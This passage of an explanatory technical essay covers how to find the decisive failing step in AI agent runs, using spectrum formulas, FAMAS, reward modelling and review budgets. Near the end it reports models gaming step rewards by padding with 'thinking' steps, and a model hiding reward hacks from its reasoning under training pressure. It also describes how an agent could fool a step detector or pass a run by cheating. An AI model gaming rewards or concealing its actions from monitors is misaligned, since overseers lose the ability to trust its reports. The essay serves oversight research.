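Tarantula = (a/F) / (a/F + b/P),

Kulczynski2 = ½ · (a/F + a/(a + b)).

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, applied this idea to agents with a method called FAMAS. It repeats a failed task 20 times, and some repeats succeed by chance. A language model turns each log into a list of agents, actions and results, and groups entries that mean the same thing. An action gets a high score if it is common in failed runs and rare in successful ones.

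In one of their examples, an agent uses an inaccurate description to search for a scientific paper, and the wrong results mislead it for the rest of the run. A prompted judge instead picked a later step that contained the words "file not found". The table shows how the three formulas would score these two steps and the opening plan, using invented counts for ten failed and ten passed runs.

| Step | Failed runs with it | Passed runs with it | Ochiai | Tarantula | Kulczynski2 |
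|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate search | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Missing file | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Opening plan | 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Unlike the elimination in the Kolbe example, these formulas do not rule out a step just because it appears in a passed run. The inaccurate search keeps a high score even though two runs recovered from it. The method therefore suits agents better than the strict standard assumption does.

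Tarantula gives the top score to anything that happened only in failed runs, however rarely. Agent runs contain many one-off steps, so many steps tie for first place, and Ge and colleagues count a tie as a miss. This probably explains why Tarantula found only 2.2% of decisive errors on Who&When. Ochiai found 21.7% and Kulczynski2 found 21.2%. The best GPT-4o method without access to the correct answers found 13.5%.

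FAMAS itself reached 29.3%, with 23.8% on short runs and 41.4% on long ones. It multiplies a version of Kulczynski2 by several factors, one of which rewards repetition within the failed run:

α = 1 + log(f) / log(1/λ),

where f is the number of times the action occurs and λ is 0.9. An action that occurs once gets a factor of 1, while one that occurs twice gets about 7.6. Repetition therefore has a very large effect on the ranking. This helps when an agent keeps repeating the original mistake, but it could favor harmless retries too.

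FAMAS's 41.4% on long runs and SOAP's 34.5% measure different things. FAMAS ranks groups of equivalent actions, so a correct result may point to several steps in the run, while SOAP must name a single step. FAMAS also takes about 105 minutes per failure, and up to 248 minutes for complex runs, mostly because it has to repeat the task.

Repeating a task is also unsafe if the agent sends emails or spends money. Some tasks are so hard that every repeat fails. Then b is zero for every step, so both Ochiai and Kulczynski2 rank the most common step first, which is likely to be the opening plan.

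### Learning step rewards from scores for whole runs

Reward modelling is a related problem in which a learner tries to infer what people value from their judgements of an agent's behavior. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treated each run as a bag whose label is a number, the total reward. They assume that this total is a sum over steps:

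G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and h is a memory of what has happened so far, which the function δ updates after each step. In one of the tasks, entering a treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, so the same position can be worth something in one run and nothing in another.

They trained four models to predict the total for each run, then compared the models' step rewards with the true ones. The table shows mean squared error on the key task, where lower is better.

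| Model | Error on totals | Error on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up step rewards, no memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Predicts the total from its final memory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Adds up step rewards, with memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted totals best had ten times the step error of the last model. It was hardly better at scoring steps than the model without memory, which could not predict totals at all. Its step error varied widely between training runs, but it also scored steps poorly on other tasks.

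The reason is that Early and colleagues trained the model only on the accuracy of its final prediction, then calculated each step's reward as the change in its predicted total from the step before. The last two models compute step rewards first and add them up to get the total, so training at least adjusts the rewards themselves.

These labels are more informative than a pass or fail, and they came from a program rather than people. Early and colleagues tested noisy labels by swapping some of them between runs. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best model did as badly as the model without memory did on clean labels. Summing over steps is also a poor way to represent failures, since a hundred good steps do not make up for one that deletes the customer's data.

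### A review budget

Suppose a failed run has 200 steps and one of them contains the error, with every position equally likely. A reviewer who reads in order and stops at the error will read (200 + 1)/2 = 100.5 steps on average.

Now suppose a detector ranks the steps, and the error is among its top ten 60% of the time. The reviewer reads those ten first and then, if necessary, the other 190 in order. In the 60% of cases where the detector succeeds, this takes at most ten steps. In the rest, it takes ten plus an average of 95.5. The overall average is at most

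0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 105.5 = 48.2 steps,

less than half as many as before. In general, if the error is among the top k of N steps with probability p, the average is at most k + (1 − p)(N − k + 1)/2.

This depends on there being an error and on the reviewer recognizing it on sight. If the run failed because a server was down, the reviewer will read all 200 steps regardless of the ranking. If the reviewer recognizes the error only 80% of the time, the average number of steps read rises to about 79, compared with 120 without the detector, and the reviewer misses the error in one run in five.

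A step may also make no sense without its neighbors. If judging each of the top ten steps requires reading five steps, the first stage means reading up to 50 steps, and the average rises to about 80, a saving of only a fifth.

The decisive errors in the long runs in Who&When tend to come early, at about the 16th of 52 steps on average, so a reviewer reading in order reaches them after about 16 steps. SOAP put the decisive error among its top five steps 50.6% of the time. Using this detector first would take about 13 steps, if the errors it misses come no later than the others. Saving three steps per run may not justify using a detector. If errors were spread evenly, the saving would be larger, since the formula gives about 17 steps with the detector, against 26.5 for reading in order.

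The saving should be larger for errors deep in a long run, but detectors have done worst on these. The 60% in the example is an assumption, and no result on 200-step runs yet supports it.

### Training an agent on step scores

Developers can also use step scores as rewards, so that an agent learns from each step instead of only from the final result. The results depend heavily on how they combine the scores. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a model trained this way on reasoning problems learned to write only "thinking" steps, which got high scores, and never solved the problems.

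The paper's remedy is to credit each step with the lowest reward from that step onward:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ).

Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Their sum is 2.8 and their minimum is 0.1. If the model adds five empty thinking steps with rewards of 0.9, the sum rises to 7.3 but the minimum stays at 0.1, so scoring by the minimum removes the incentive to pad. In a training example from the paper, using the minimum lowered the probability of every step in a flawed solution, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

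Taking the minimum step score is another form of the standard assumption, since it makes a solution only as good as its worst step. It removes the reward for padding, but the scores can still be wrong. If a detector gives the lowest score to a late retry instead of the original mistake, the agent learns to avoid retrying.

Training can also make the scores less reliable by changing what the agent writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the penalty for *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model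 did not mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

The experiment did not involve a step detector, but the same thing could happen with one. Detectors such as SOAP read the agent's messages, so an agent trained against their scores could lower those scores by dropping suspicious wording while taking the same actions. Reviewers who relied on the scores would then be worse off than before. Keeping the detector out of training avoids this problem, but training on outcomes alone still rewards any cheating that the tests miss.

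### When reviewers stop reading

Ranking steps makes the most sense when the aim is to improve an agent and no single error is critical. Suppose a developer has 1,000 failed runs like the one in the review budget. Reading the ten highest-ranked steps of each run would find 600 errors, while reading ten random steps would find about 50. Even inaccurate methods can be useful at this scale. The GPT-4o judges that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely identified the right step, but their answers across all the long runs, taken together, correctly showed which agent was most often responsible.

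The same 60% is much less reassuring when someone must approve each run, for example before its code is deployed. A reviewer who reads only the top ten steps misses 400 of the 1,000 errors. These are probably not a random sample, because detectors respond to visible trouble such as failed tool calls, and a plausible but wrong assumption may leave no such trace.

Reviewers may well stop early if a tool lets them, as the people who judged flagged news articles for Yang and colleagues probably did. Finding an error among the top ten steps gives a reviewer even more reason to stop, but the TRAIL runs contain nearly six errors on average, so the reviewer could miss others.

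As a safeguard, reviewers can also read some random steps. If they read ten random steps from the other 190 in each of the 1,000 runs, they would find about 21 of the 400 missed errors. This doubles the reading and finds few of the errors, but multiplying the number found by 19 gives an estimate of how many the detector misses, with a margin of error of about 170. The sample should include some passed runs, since a run that passed by cheating would otherwise never reach a reviewer.
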